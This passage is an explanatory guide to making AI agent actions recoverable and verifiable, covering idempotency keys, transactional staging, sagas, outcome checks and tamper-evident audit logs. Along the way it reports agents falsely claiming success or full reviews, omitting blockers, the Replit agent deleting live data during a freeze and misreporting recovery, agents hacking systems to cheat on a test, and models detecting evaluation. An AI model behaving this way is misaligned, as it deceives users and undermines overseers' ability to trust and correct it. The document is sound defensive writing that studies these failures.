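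Adding keys to the requests reduced this only to 45%, because only three of the twelve services recognised them. Those three produced no duplicates. The researchers then added support for keys to all twelve services and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Of the tasks the agents could complete when there was no fault, the share they completed correctly despite the fault rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. A key has no effect if the service ignores it, so a team has to read each service's documentation before relying on one.

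In *UndoBench*, the software resent calls automatically. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) instead let the agents decide what to do after an error and told them to perform every action exactly once. The strongest models usually checked whether the change had gone through before retrying. When only the confirmation was missing, they produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. Automatic retries were harmful here too, reducing the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Many programming libraries retry failed requests by default, and this is worth switching off for any write that doesn't carry a key.

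Checking for an existing refund before retrying prevents duplicates only if the first request already appears in the list of refunds. If that request is stuck between the shop and the payment company, the list is empty, so the agent reasonably tries again, and then both requests arrive. In this situation, even the strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, the figure was 74%.

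Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this for a write without a key. Suppose that after a timeout, the agent always finishes the task within a time T if the first request got lost. Let λ be the delay before a lookup shows a new change, and let δ be the time that a stuck request takes to arrive. The agent will then act twice whenever

δ > T + λ.

The proof compares a situation where the request got lost with one where it is stuck and will arrive after δ. Until the stuck request arrives, every lookup returns the same result in both situations, so the agent behaves the same way. The agent has to resend a lost request to finish the task, so it also resends a stuck one, and the stuck request then arrives as a duplicate. For example, if the agent always finishes within five minutes and the list of refunds lags by two minutes, a request stuck for eight minutes leads to a double refund.

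Waiting longer helps if somebody knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish it. When the delays in Li's tests ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than keys. The agent can also pass the case to a person, which avoids the duplicate but makes the customer wait.

When every service accepted keys, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. When software attached the keys instead, every action was done exactly once in 99% of runs. So in the shop, the enforcement point should attach the key rather than leave it to the model. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

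Keys are also limited because each one covers only one request. Sah and colleagues also interrupted four tasks halfway through a multi-part change, such as a database update that had created only some of its tables. Neither automatic retries nor keys recovered any of the runs. In one task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every new attempt. Checking the state first helped with only one of the four tasks, because detecting a half-finished change doesn't give the agent a way to complete or remove it.

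### Cordon: a whole task as one transaction

Databases have long prevented half-finished changes with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to everything an agent does in one task.

The paper's main example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads log files that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step is normal for the job, but the API key may end up in the message through the summary. Someone who sees only the last call can't tell where its text came from.

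Cordon intercepts each tool call. It applies local changes, such as writing or deleting a file, to a separate copy known as shadow state. The agent sees its own changes there and can build on them, but the real files stay as they were. For shell commands, Cordon copies the working folder, adds the changes made so far and runs the command in the copy. It blocks network access by default, since a command could otherwise send data out directly.

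External effects, such as emails, wait in an outbox. Each entry contains the recipient, the content, the required permission and an idempotency key.

While a task runs, Cordon also records the task's lineage, meaning which results went into which later steps. In the example, the lineage links the log file to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. A filter that searches outgoing text for passwords can miss a secret that the model has reworded, but the lineage still links the message to the log.

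At the end of the task, Cordon decides about everything together. Let T be the transaction, W and D its local writes and deletions, and E its external effects. C_t stands for the constraints at the time of the decision, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. The condition is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon commits only if the task as a whole satisfies the current constraints, every external effect is still in the outbox, and it can still undo every local change. If so, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved effects. Otherwise, it discards the copy and cancels the effects in the outbox.

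Most of the difficulty is in writing the rules that define "valid". One rule forbids any path in the lineage from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. Another limits how many files a task may delete.

Staging doesn't suit every action, because a request waiting in the outbox can't return a real answer. An agent can hold back a message to colleagues until the end, but it has to make a hotel booking sooner if the next step needs the confirmation number.

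### When Cordon crashes halfway

A crash during the commit could leave some files changed and others not, which is just what a transaction should prevent. Before it commits, Cordon therefore saves a list of all the staged changes, deletions and waiting effects. What it does after a restart depends on how far it had got:

| State at the time of the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Transaction prepared, no record that a command ran | Aborts |
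| Some commands ran | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far they got |
| Checking the transaction | Checks it again |
| About to commit | Finishes if the staged files still match the saved list, and otherwise rolls back |
| External effect already sent | Resends it only with evidence that the first attempt didn't complete, and otherwise records it for follow-up |

The last row is another case of the refund problem. Cordon can restore files by itself, but it can't determine by itself whether an email was sent. Recording the uncertainty and leaving it for a person to resolve seems right, as long as someone reads the records.

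### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, including leaked secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45 tasks. The researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 of these effects, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

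In one case, the agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. A check on the command's name would not have caught this. Cordon ran the command in the copy, detected which file it changed and blocked the commit.

Cordon's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers built the tasks and adapted the strategies that Cordon beat. All 45 tasks were also risky, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a system that refused to commit anything would also have scored 45.

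In a separate test on ordinary tasks, the agent solved 90.0% of a set of tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It also solved every task in a set from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, both with and without Cordon. Cordon evidently doesn't block most normal work, but these figures don't show how often it would ask somebody for approval unnecessarily.

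The rollback results are more convincing because they don't depend on what counts as risky. The researchers scripted five failed agent runs and undid them in 15 trials. Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's standard commands for restoring files took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track. The task couldn't continue in any of those trials. When the untracked files were also removed, it could continue in 12 of 15, and the other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

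Cordon can roll back quickly by discarding a copy, but it has to make that copy first. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon's processing took up 22% to 23% of the running time in the 45 tasks. When someone approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds, including the wait, instead of 26. Commands also take longer to start in larger folders.

Like any enforcement point, Cordon covers only the actions that go through it. It can block a plugin whose changes it can't observe, or record that the plugin ran, but it can't undo those changes.

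### Sagas: undoing steps that have already committed

If a task needs real confirmations along the way, its actions can't all be committed together at the end. For such tasks, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga splits a long process into steps that commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensating action that offsets it.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of agents. They write T₁ to Tₙ for the steps and C₁ to Cₙ for the compensating actions. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

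Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

The system undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the travel example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home. If the train is full, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight to Berlin.

The traveller can still lose money when bookings are cancelled. If the hotel keeps 50 euros and the airline 200, the loss is 250 euros. The agent can reduce this risk by taking the steps most likely to fail first and those that are expensive to cancel last. Here, it could check or book the train before paying for the flight. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so a problem late in the trip doesn't have to mean cancelling everything.

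To cancel a booking, an agent needs its confirmation number, the cancellation terms and the deadline. Chang and Geng store this information outside the model, because models can lose track of details in a long conversation. In one of their tests, Claude 3.7 had to rearrange a family dinner after a delayed flight. It sent the host out while the turkey was in the oven, although the instructions said that somebody had to stay at home. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, but it makes sense to keep booking numbers in a database even with a newer model. The experiments were planning puzzles like the dinner problem, so they give little evidence about how often a real cancellation succeeds.

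Sagas also lack some of the protection of a transaction, because other people can see the state between the steps and act on it. While the agents hold the hotel room in Berlin, the hotel may turn away a guest who would have stayed.

The compensating action can also fail. A cancellation can time out just like a refund, so it needs its own idempotency key, and someone has to handle the cases where it never goes through. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as a separate kind of failure but haven't tested it.

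### STRATUS: no change without an undo

STRATUS is stricter in its cloud repairs and lets an agent make a change only if there is a matching action to undo it. It records each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the change affected. To undo a repair, a separate agent goes through the stack from the newest change to the oldest and restores each earlier state. A saga uses the same backward order, but STRATUS aims to restore the old state exactly, not just to make up for the change.

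STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by how unhealthy the system is before and after it. The severity of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of machines out of order, and the weights w reflect how much each matters. STRATUS keeps the repair if the system is still running and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it undoes everything. In one example, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the repair and the severity returns to 15. In another, it goes from 12 up to 18 and then down to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair.

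Chen and colleagues prove that between repairs, the severity never exceeds its starting value. They assume that only one agent makes changes at a time, that each repair has a limited number of commands (they chose 20), and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. They admit that the last assumption doesn't always hold, for example when a change affects data inside an application or another company's system. The proof doesn't cover severity during a repair. The agents work on a live system, so its users may well notice the rise from 15 to 30 before STRATUS undoes it.

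On two benchmarks, using GPT-4o and other models of that period, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as the best earlier agents. The researchers credit much of this to the undo mechanism, which lets an agent try a risky repair, reverse it if it fails and try something else. An agent without it has to continue from the state its last attempt left behind. Being able to undo actions can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer.

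### What nobody can take back

None of these techniques can recall a sent email, a disclosed secret or a parcel on its way to the wrong address. If an agent discloses a password, the shop can change it to stop further use, but can't recover anything a stranger has already copied.

Compensation gets harder as more people act on the change. If the shop notices a double refund within a minute, it may be able to stop the second payment. A week later, the customer may have spent the money, and the shop must also correct any monthly figures it has already reported.

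For these actions, the shop has to guard against mistakes before the commit. It can issue the refund first and send the email only after the payment company confirms the refund, so a timeout never leads to a promise that the shop has to withdraw. It can also hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes, which few customers would mind, and delete the message if somebody notices a wrong amount in that time.

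## Checking that the right change happened and nothing else did

Holding an email for ten minutes helps only if a person or program finds the wrong amount in that time. Outcome validation compares the external state after an action with the intended result. It needs to check both that the intended change happened and that no unintended changes did.

For the customer with the broken lamp, the first check passes if the payment company lists one refund of 40 euros to the right card. The second passes if the agent changed no other order, address or account. The second check is easier to forget because nobody is waiting for its result.

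Both fit in one line. Let B be the state before the action and A the state after it, and let diff(B, A) be the set of all differences between them. I stands for the intended changes and P for harmless by-products, such as a new "last updated" time on the order. The action is correct if

I ⊆ diff(B, A) ⊆ I ∪ P.

The left half requires every intended change to be there, and the right half allows nothing else except the by-products.

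### What a tool's "success" covers

A success message usually means that a program accepted a request. The change the user wanted may still be missing.

Sometimes the success message itself is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered how websites behaved. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and received a forged response with the code 200, which web servers use to report success. The agent ended the run at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

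Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every altered run complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but more than half of those had also failed. The researchers designed the tasks to trip agents up, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents perform on ordinary websites, but loading one more page would have exposed the forged return.

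In other cases the agent makes a real change in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update followed a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project. Every step had worked, and a check for the new branch would have succeeded, but the pull request hadn't changed. Checks should therefore cover the place where the person who asked for the change will look for it.

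A tool can also report success when a change is unfinished. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, meirelon described trying to delete an old volume. The command-line tool printed that the volume was deleted, and the API returned "true", but the volume stayed in the list. meirelon looked it up in two ways after each attempt, tried attaching it to a new service and deleting the service, and reported a bug after five attempts.

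Railway's support bot said that the deletion had worked and that a volume still shows up in queries during the 48-hour wait. meirelon accepted the explanation and marked the thread as solved, so the thread doesn't show whether the volume disappeared on time.

meirelon was more careful than the browser agent, and still reached the wrong conclusion, because the success message didn't mention what the list should look like in the meantime. Right after the call, the expected state was "present and queued for deletion", and 48 hours later it was "gone". meirelon suggested that the message mention the waiting period, which would have ended the search at the first attempt.

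With a refund, the same mistake could have paid the customer twice. So a check needs a "not known yet" result as well as "confirmed" and "contradicted". That result should lead to another check, never to a retry of the action.

Agents can also keep acting after they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes. In 201 of them, it did not report success and mostly kept moving instead.

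### What agents report about their own work

An agent's closing message is weaker evidence than a tool's response, because the model can write "your refund has been processed" without having called the refund tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one case, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that wasn't in the database.

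Agents failed 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of them. On the airline and shop tasks, false claims made up 45–48% of failures, or about one run in ten overall. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels on 200 of them.

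In telecoms, only 3% of failures came with a false claim, possibly because the simulated customer could see the state of the phone and would notice if nothing had changed. Advani warns that a single field with 15 false claims is too little evidence to prove this.

Newer models make false claims too, at least about how thorough they have been. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context, so the models had no technical reason to skip any. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

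In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

The models misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs, but it never just omitted the unread files from its report. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in 65.9% it didn't mention the unread files. A team that searches reports for false statements would catch most of Opus's misleading reports and few of Grok's.

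OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Results on most other alignment tests were about the same. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The word "deception" suggests intent, but an unintentional omission leaves the user no better off.

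The harness can fill some of these gaps because it has a record of which calls failed or were refused. It can attach a list of those calls to every report, so the user sees them even if the model leaves them out.

False reports also occur outside tests. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes.

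### The Replit agent's report of a permanent loss

An agent can also be wrong when it reports bad news. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was using the Replit agent that wiped live data during a freeze in July 2025.

Lemkin described what followed in posts on X. When he asked about recovering the database, the agent said that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore it and that all earlier versions were destroyed. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable in his own post. He confirmed that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

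The agent correctly reported that the data was gone from the live database, but it was wrong that nobody could get it back. A user who believed it might have started to rebuild the records by hand, as Crane did at PocketOS, or overwritten something that the recovery needed. To find out whether a backup exists, a user can check the hosting company's backup list or ask its support staff, since the model has no special information about backups, even when it caused the loss.

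Lemkin had already complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports. That gave him reason to distrust its good news, but no reason to think its bad news was more reliable.

### Reading the record back

The simplest check is to look up the record after changing it, as LedgerAgent requires before it treats a change as fact. The lookup takes one extra call and would have caught the forged return and the $686 refund that didn't exist.

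Software should read the record, or at least do the comparison. If the model reads the record and writes "confirmed", that is another claim by the model, which Zhu and Cai don't accept as verification.

Comparing the record of a change with the agent's own call shows only that the call took effect. Suppose a customer complains about a lamp and the agent refunds a chair from the same order. The payment record will still match the call. To find the mistake, the shop needs the intended change from another source, such as a form in which the customer picked the damaged item before the agent got involved.

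A read can also return old data, because many systems copy their data to several servers, and a copy may not contain the latest change for a few seconds. The shop also can't learn anything about other records by reading one record back.

### Comparing the state before and after

To find unintended changes, the software has to compare more than the target record. On a small system, it can save a full copy before the task and list every difference afterwards. In the shop, customers placing orders and the warehouse shipping them cause hundreds of other changes in the same minute, so the agent's mistake would be hard to find in a full comparison.

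One way to avoid this problem is to give the agent its own database login and list only the changes made under it. For a single refund, the list should contain a few entries, all about one order. If it also contains a change to an address, something went wrong.

That fails if the agent gets another login, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token. The shop can cover this gap by checking a few totals that should barely change during a refund task, such as the number of open accounts, the number of stored files and the age of the newest backup. These totals would show a sudden drop of 400 accounts, but not a single wrong address.

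A comparison also misses changes in systems it doesn't include. Comparing database states can't detect that the agent read a customer's data and passed it on, because reading data doesn't change the database.

### Reconciling with a second system

If two systems record the same event independently, their records can be checked against each other. Besides refunds that bypassed the policy, the shop's nightly comparison with the payment company's list can reveal refunds that the payment company never paid, that appear twice, or that have different amounts. At PocketOS, Stripe still had customers who were missing from the restored database, so comparing the two customer lists would have produced the names Crane had to add.

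The lists have to be independent. meirelon checked the volume with both the command-line tool and the API, but both described the same record at Railway, so the second check added almost nothing. The lists can also agree and both be wrong. If the agent refunds the chair by mistake, the shop's database and the payment company will both record that refund.

The customer is a second observer, as in the telecoms tests. Customers will usually complain if they get no refund, but may not if they get two.

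### Letting another model judge

Many teams have a second model read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on the τ²-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

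No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when Advani removed the closing message, which raised its score from 0.576 to 0.640. Tests on AppWorld, another benchmark, had no closing messages. There, judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

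A simple statistical program that counted words scored 0.83 on runs of tasks it hadn't seen. The 10% of runs it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it in the shop. It suits a team that wants to choose which runs a person should read.

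The judges in this test were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had to infer from a conversation what a shop could simply look up in its database. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) uses a sounder method, in which a program works out from the recorded state how far the task has got before anyone reads the model's progress report.

A judge is more useful where no field holds the answer. It can look at the customer's photo, for example, and decide whether the lamp is broken. It should get the customer's request and the list of changes but, like auto mode's classifier, no explanation from the agent.

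### When to look again

An immediate check can't cover what happens later. The right time for a second check depends on the system's own delays, so the team should write them down for each tool, next to its grade. For the refund agent, the checks might look like this:

| Action | Check at once | Check again |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | The call changed nothing and returned only this customer's orders | Not needed |
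| Edit address | The order has the new address, and the customer's other orders are unchanged | At dispatch, when the parcel label should carry the new address |
| Issue refund | The payment company lists exactly one refund for this lamp | That night against the full list, and a few days later in case the bank returned the money |
| Email customer | The mail service accepted one message, and the amount in it matches the refund | After an hour, in case the message bounced |
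| Close account | Only this account is blocked | Before the 30 days end, while staff can still reopen it, and afterwards to confirm that the data is gone |

Most of these checks are database lookups that cost very little, so the shop can run them on all 1,000 cases a day. It needs people only for contradictions and results that are still unknown after the expected delay.

The check on closed accounts has to come well before the thirtieth day. In the parcel locker case, each of the 400 accounts would pass the immediate check, because the agent closed exactly the ones it meant to close. Only a count of closures per day, or a customer complaint, would show that the intention was wrong.

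### The right result by a forbidden route

An agent can leave the database exactly as it should be and still have broken the rules. Suppose it refunds the right lamp without checking that the person writing is the customer. If they are, the final state is correct, but skipping the check could also let an impostor get a refund.

This seems to be common. Advani cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who examined runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had graded as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs contained procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check or inventing a message. Cao and colleagues used language models to judge some of the violations, and Advani's results are a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

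Comparing states cannot detect such a shortcut. Somebody has to check the sequence of calls against the procedure, or prevent the shortcut with a rule about earlier steps, such as the rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it.

Agents may also target the check itself. Smyth and colleagues mention an incident, reported by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. The refund agent is unlikely to try this, but the program that checks its work should still run under a login the agent can't use and read from records the agent can't edit.

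### Benchmarks that grade the final state

The same two checks work before release. Tests have the advantage that the intended change is known, because somebody has already written down the correct final state.

In τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a small database. A program then compares that database with the one a correct solution would produce, so the check fails if the agent makes an extra change or misses a required one. AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) simulates everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. Its tests allow different ways of doing a task, so they can't require one exact final database. They check for the required changes and separately fail a run that made changes no correct solution needs. An agent that pays back the right friend but also cancels an unrelated payment request would fail.

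Scores have risen a lot. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and about 49% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 30% of its harder ones. In τ²-bench runs that Advani collected from models of late 2025 and early 2026, agents succeeded in 78% of the airline and shop runs and 89% of the telecoms runs. Even older results, such as GPT-4's 14% on WebArena's web tasks, are only of historical interest.

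A high benchmark score doesn't carry over to a particular shop, because its tools, rules and customers differ from the benchmark's, but the shop can use the same method. It can make a copy of its database with invented customers, write 100 complaints based on real ones, and note which records each complaint should change. A run passes if those records changed and no others did. Some of the complaints should be ones the agent must refuse, leaving the database unchanged, because otherwise an agent that always pays would do well.

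### Eight runs in a row

Agents don't behave the same way each time, so passing a task once is weak evidence that an agent will pass it again. Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. In 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and its failures are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

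0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

At least one run fails in about a third of such series. The refund agent may well get the same complaint from eight different customers.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a team runs it n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, the estimate for four in a row is 35/70, or 50%. The team then averages over all tasks.

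The 66% figure holds only if every complaint is equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds at 95% of the complaints and always fails at the other 5%, its average is the same, but it gets eight successes in a row on 95% of them. As long as runs don't affect one another, 66% is the lowest pass^8 possible for an agent with an average of 95%.

The shop would much prefer the second agent. Both fail in about 50 of 1,000 cases a day, and the first could fail on any kind of complaint. The second always fails on the same kinds, so the shop can identify them in testing and send those complaints to staff.

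### No violation in 300 tests

Success rates are easier to measure than rare disasters. Suppose the shop runs 300 independent tests and the agent never breaks a rule. The true rate of violations may still be well above zero. To find the highest rate p that fits the result reasonably well, one can ask at what rate a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of cases would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At 1,000 cases a day, it would break the rule about ten times a day. When every test is clean, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate. If one of the 300 tests shows a violation, the full calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

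To rule out a violation rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 tests with no violations, and few shops will write that many. Running the same 100 complaints 300 times each doesn't give 30,000 independent tests, because every run leaves out the kinds of complaint that nobody thought of.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which has become less certain. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

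Live cases avoid both problems, and the refund agent handles 30,000 of them a month. If the outcome checks run on every case and find no violation, the shop has its evidence after 30 days, at least for the violations those checks can detect. Its customers bear the risk in the meantime, so it makes sense to start with a refund limit of perhaps 20 euros and raise it as the cases without violations add up. If the shop changes the model, the prompt or the tools, it has a different agent, so the count starts again.

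## Keeping a log that shows what the agent did

To count cases without a violation, the shop needs an audit log that covers every case and records which agent version handled it. The shop will need the log most when, for example, a customer disputes a refund three months later. By then the shop may have changed the model, and nobody will remember the conversation.

### What an entry has to contain

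Take the customer's third 99-euro refund, which an employee had to approve. A stranger should be able to reconstruct what happened from the log:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07, case 9154 |
| Who asked | Customer 2207, signed in on the shop's website |
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Proposed call | Issue refund: order 7031, one lamp, 99 euros, to the card that paid |
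| Facts used | Price 99 euros, delivered on 12 October, earlier refunds of 198 euros in 30 days |
| Policy decision | Held under the 200-euro rule, policy version 12 |
| Approval | Employee 14 approved exactly this call at 11:05:02, after seeing a photo of the damage |
| Call as sent | Same arguments, at 11:05:03, with the idempotency key "order 7031, lamp, refund" |
| Result | The payment company accepted the refund as number R-5580 |
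| State check | At 11:06 the payment company listed one refund for this lamp, and no other order, address or account had changed |

In practice these are several entries joined by the case number, because the software has to record the proposal before the employee decides and the result after the payment company answers. Recording the proposal first also helps after a crash, because somebody can see which calls have no recorded result and need to be looked up at the payment company.

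The table lists the call twice because the agent's proposal and the executed call can differ, for example if an employee lowers the amount. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separates the two for this reason. Its log entries also identify the documents and tool results the agent had read. Without these records, nobody could trace a bad call to an email with a hidden instruction. If one agent gives work to another, the entry identifies the agent that assigned it.

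The log should take the requester's name from a login, not from the conversation. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway where each user message carries a signature made with that user's secret key, and each tool call has to refer to the latest verified message. If a customer writes "I'm the shop's manager", the log still records them as a customer.

The log should also include refused calls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did what it should or worked around the policy.

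Separate fields also make the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for particular policy decisions in artificial agent records, every result of a search by field was relevant, compared with only 1.3% of the results of an ordinary text search.

### Five questions an auditor has to answer

Nian and colleagues name five properties that a system needs before an auditor can reach a sound verdict on it:

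| Property | The auditor's question | How the refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out two refused attempts |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether the action followed the rules? | It doesn't say which policy version applied |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | All employees approve refunds under one shared login |
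| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a trace |

The third property can fail because of a single missing field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a shop that logs a million refunds without their amounts cannot tell from the log whether any of them exceeded 100 euros.

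A log's protection against tampering can be divided into four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. An append-only log prevents entries from being deleted or reordered. A hash-chained log exposes later changes, and a signed log lets outsiders check the entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

Nian and colleagues let each company decide how much of each property is enough. A company could set low thresholds and still call its log auditable, so a customer or regulator should ask what the thresholds are.

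### Why a later explanation is not a record

When someone asks a model about an earlier call, the model generates a new answer from the text currently in its context, including the question. The "confession" that the PocketOS agent wrote is therefore not a record of why it acted. A log entry is better evidence because the software that handled the call wrote it at the time.

An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent writes that it found a token in a certain file, somebody can open the file. But people and models may take the explanation as proof. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models examine records of coding agents and quote the passages behind their conclusions. The models also had to say which passages rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overestimated the share that did by 18, 46 and 55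 percentage points.

Many models also write out their reasoning before a call, and experts disagree about whether to log it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid keeping it. Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that developers record how the agent broke down its task and which plans it rejected. The shop could reasonably keep the reasoning for a few weeks as a source of leads, separate from the entries that establish what the agent did.

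### How a hash chain exposes a change

An employee who wrongly approved a refund might want to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text of any length. With a good method such as SHA-256, even a small change to the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

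In aiAuthZ, the hash of entry n is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ cₙ),

where hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, n is the entry's number, cₙ is its content, and ‖ means that the program joins the parts together. The content has to be in a fixed format, because "40" and "40.0" would give different hashes although they mean the same amount.

SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, but a toy formula shows the principle. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry number and the refund in euros, and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. For refunds of 40, 99 and 25 euros, the hashes are

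7 × 0 + 1 + 40 = 41,

7 × 41 + 2 + 99 = 388,

7 × 388 + 3 + 25 = 2,744, which leaves 744.

Now somebody changes the second refund from 99 euros to 9:

| Entry | Original refund | Stored hash | Refund after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 euros | 41 | 40 euros | 41 |
| 2 | 99 euros | 388 | **9 euros** | **298** |
| 3 | 25 euros | 744 | 25 euros | **114** |

A program that recalculates the chain finds that entry 2 should have the hash 298 but has 388. If the person also changes the stored hash to 298, it no longer matches entry 3, which still contains 388 as the hash of its predecessor. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the entry numbers. The verification program in aiAuthZ distinguishes these three kinds of break and reports the first one it finds.

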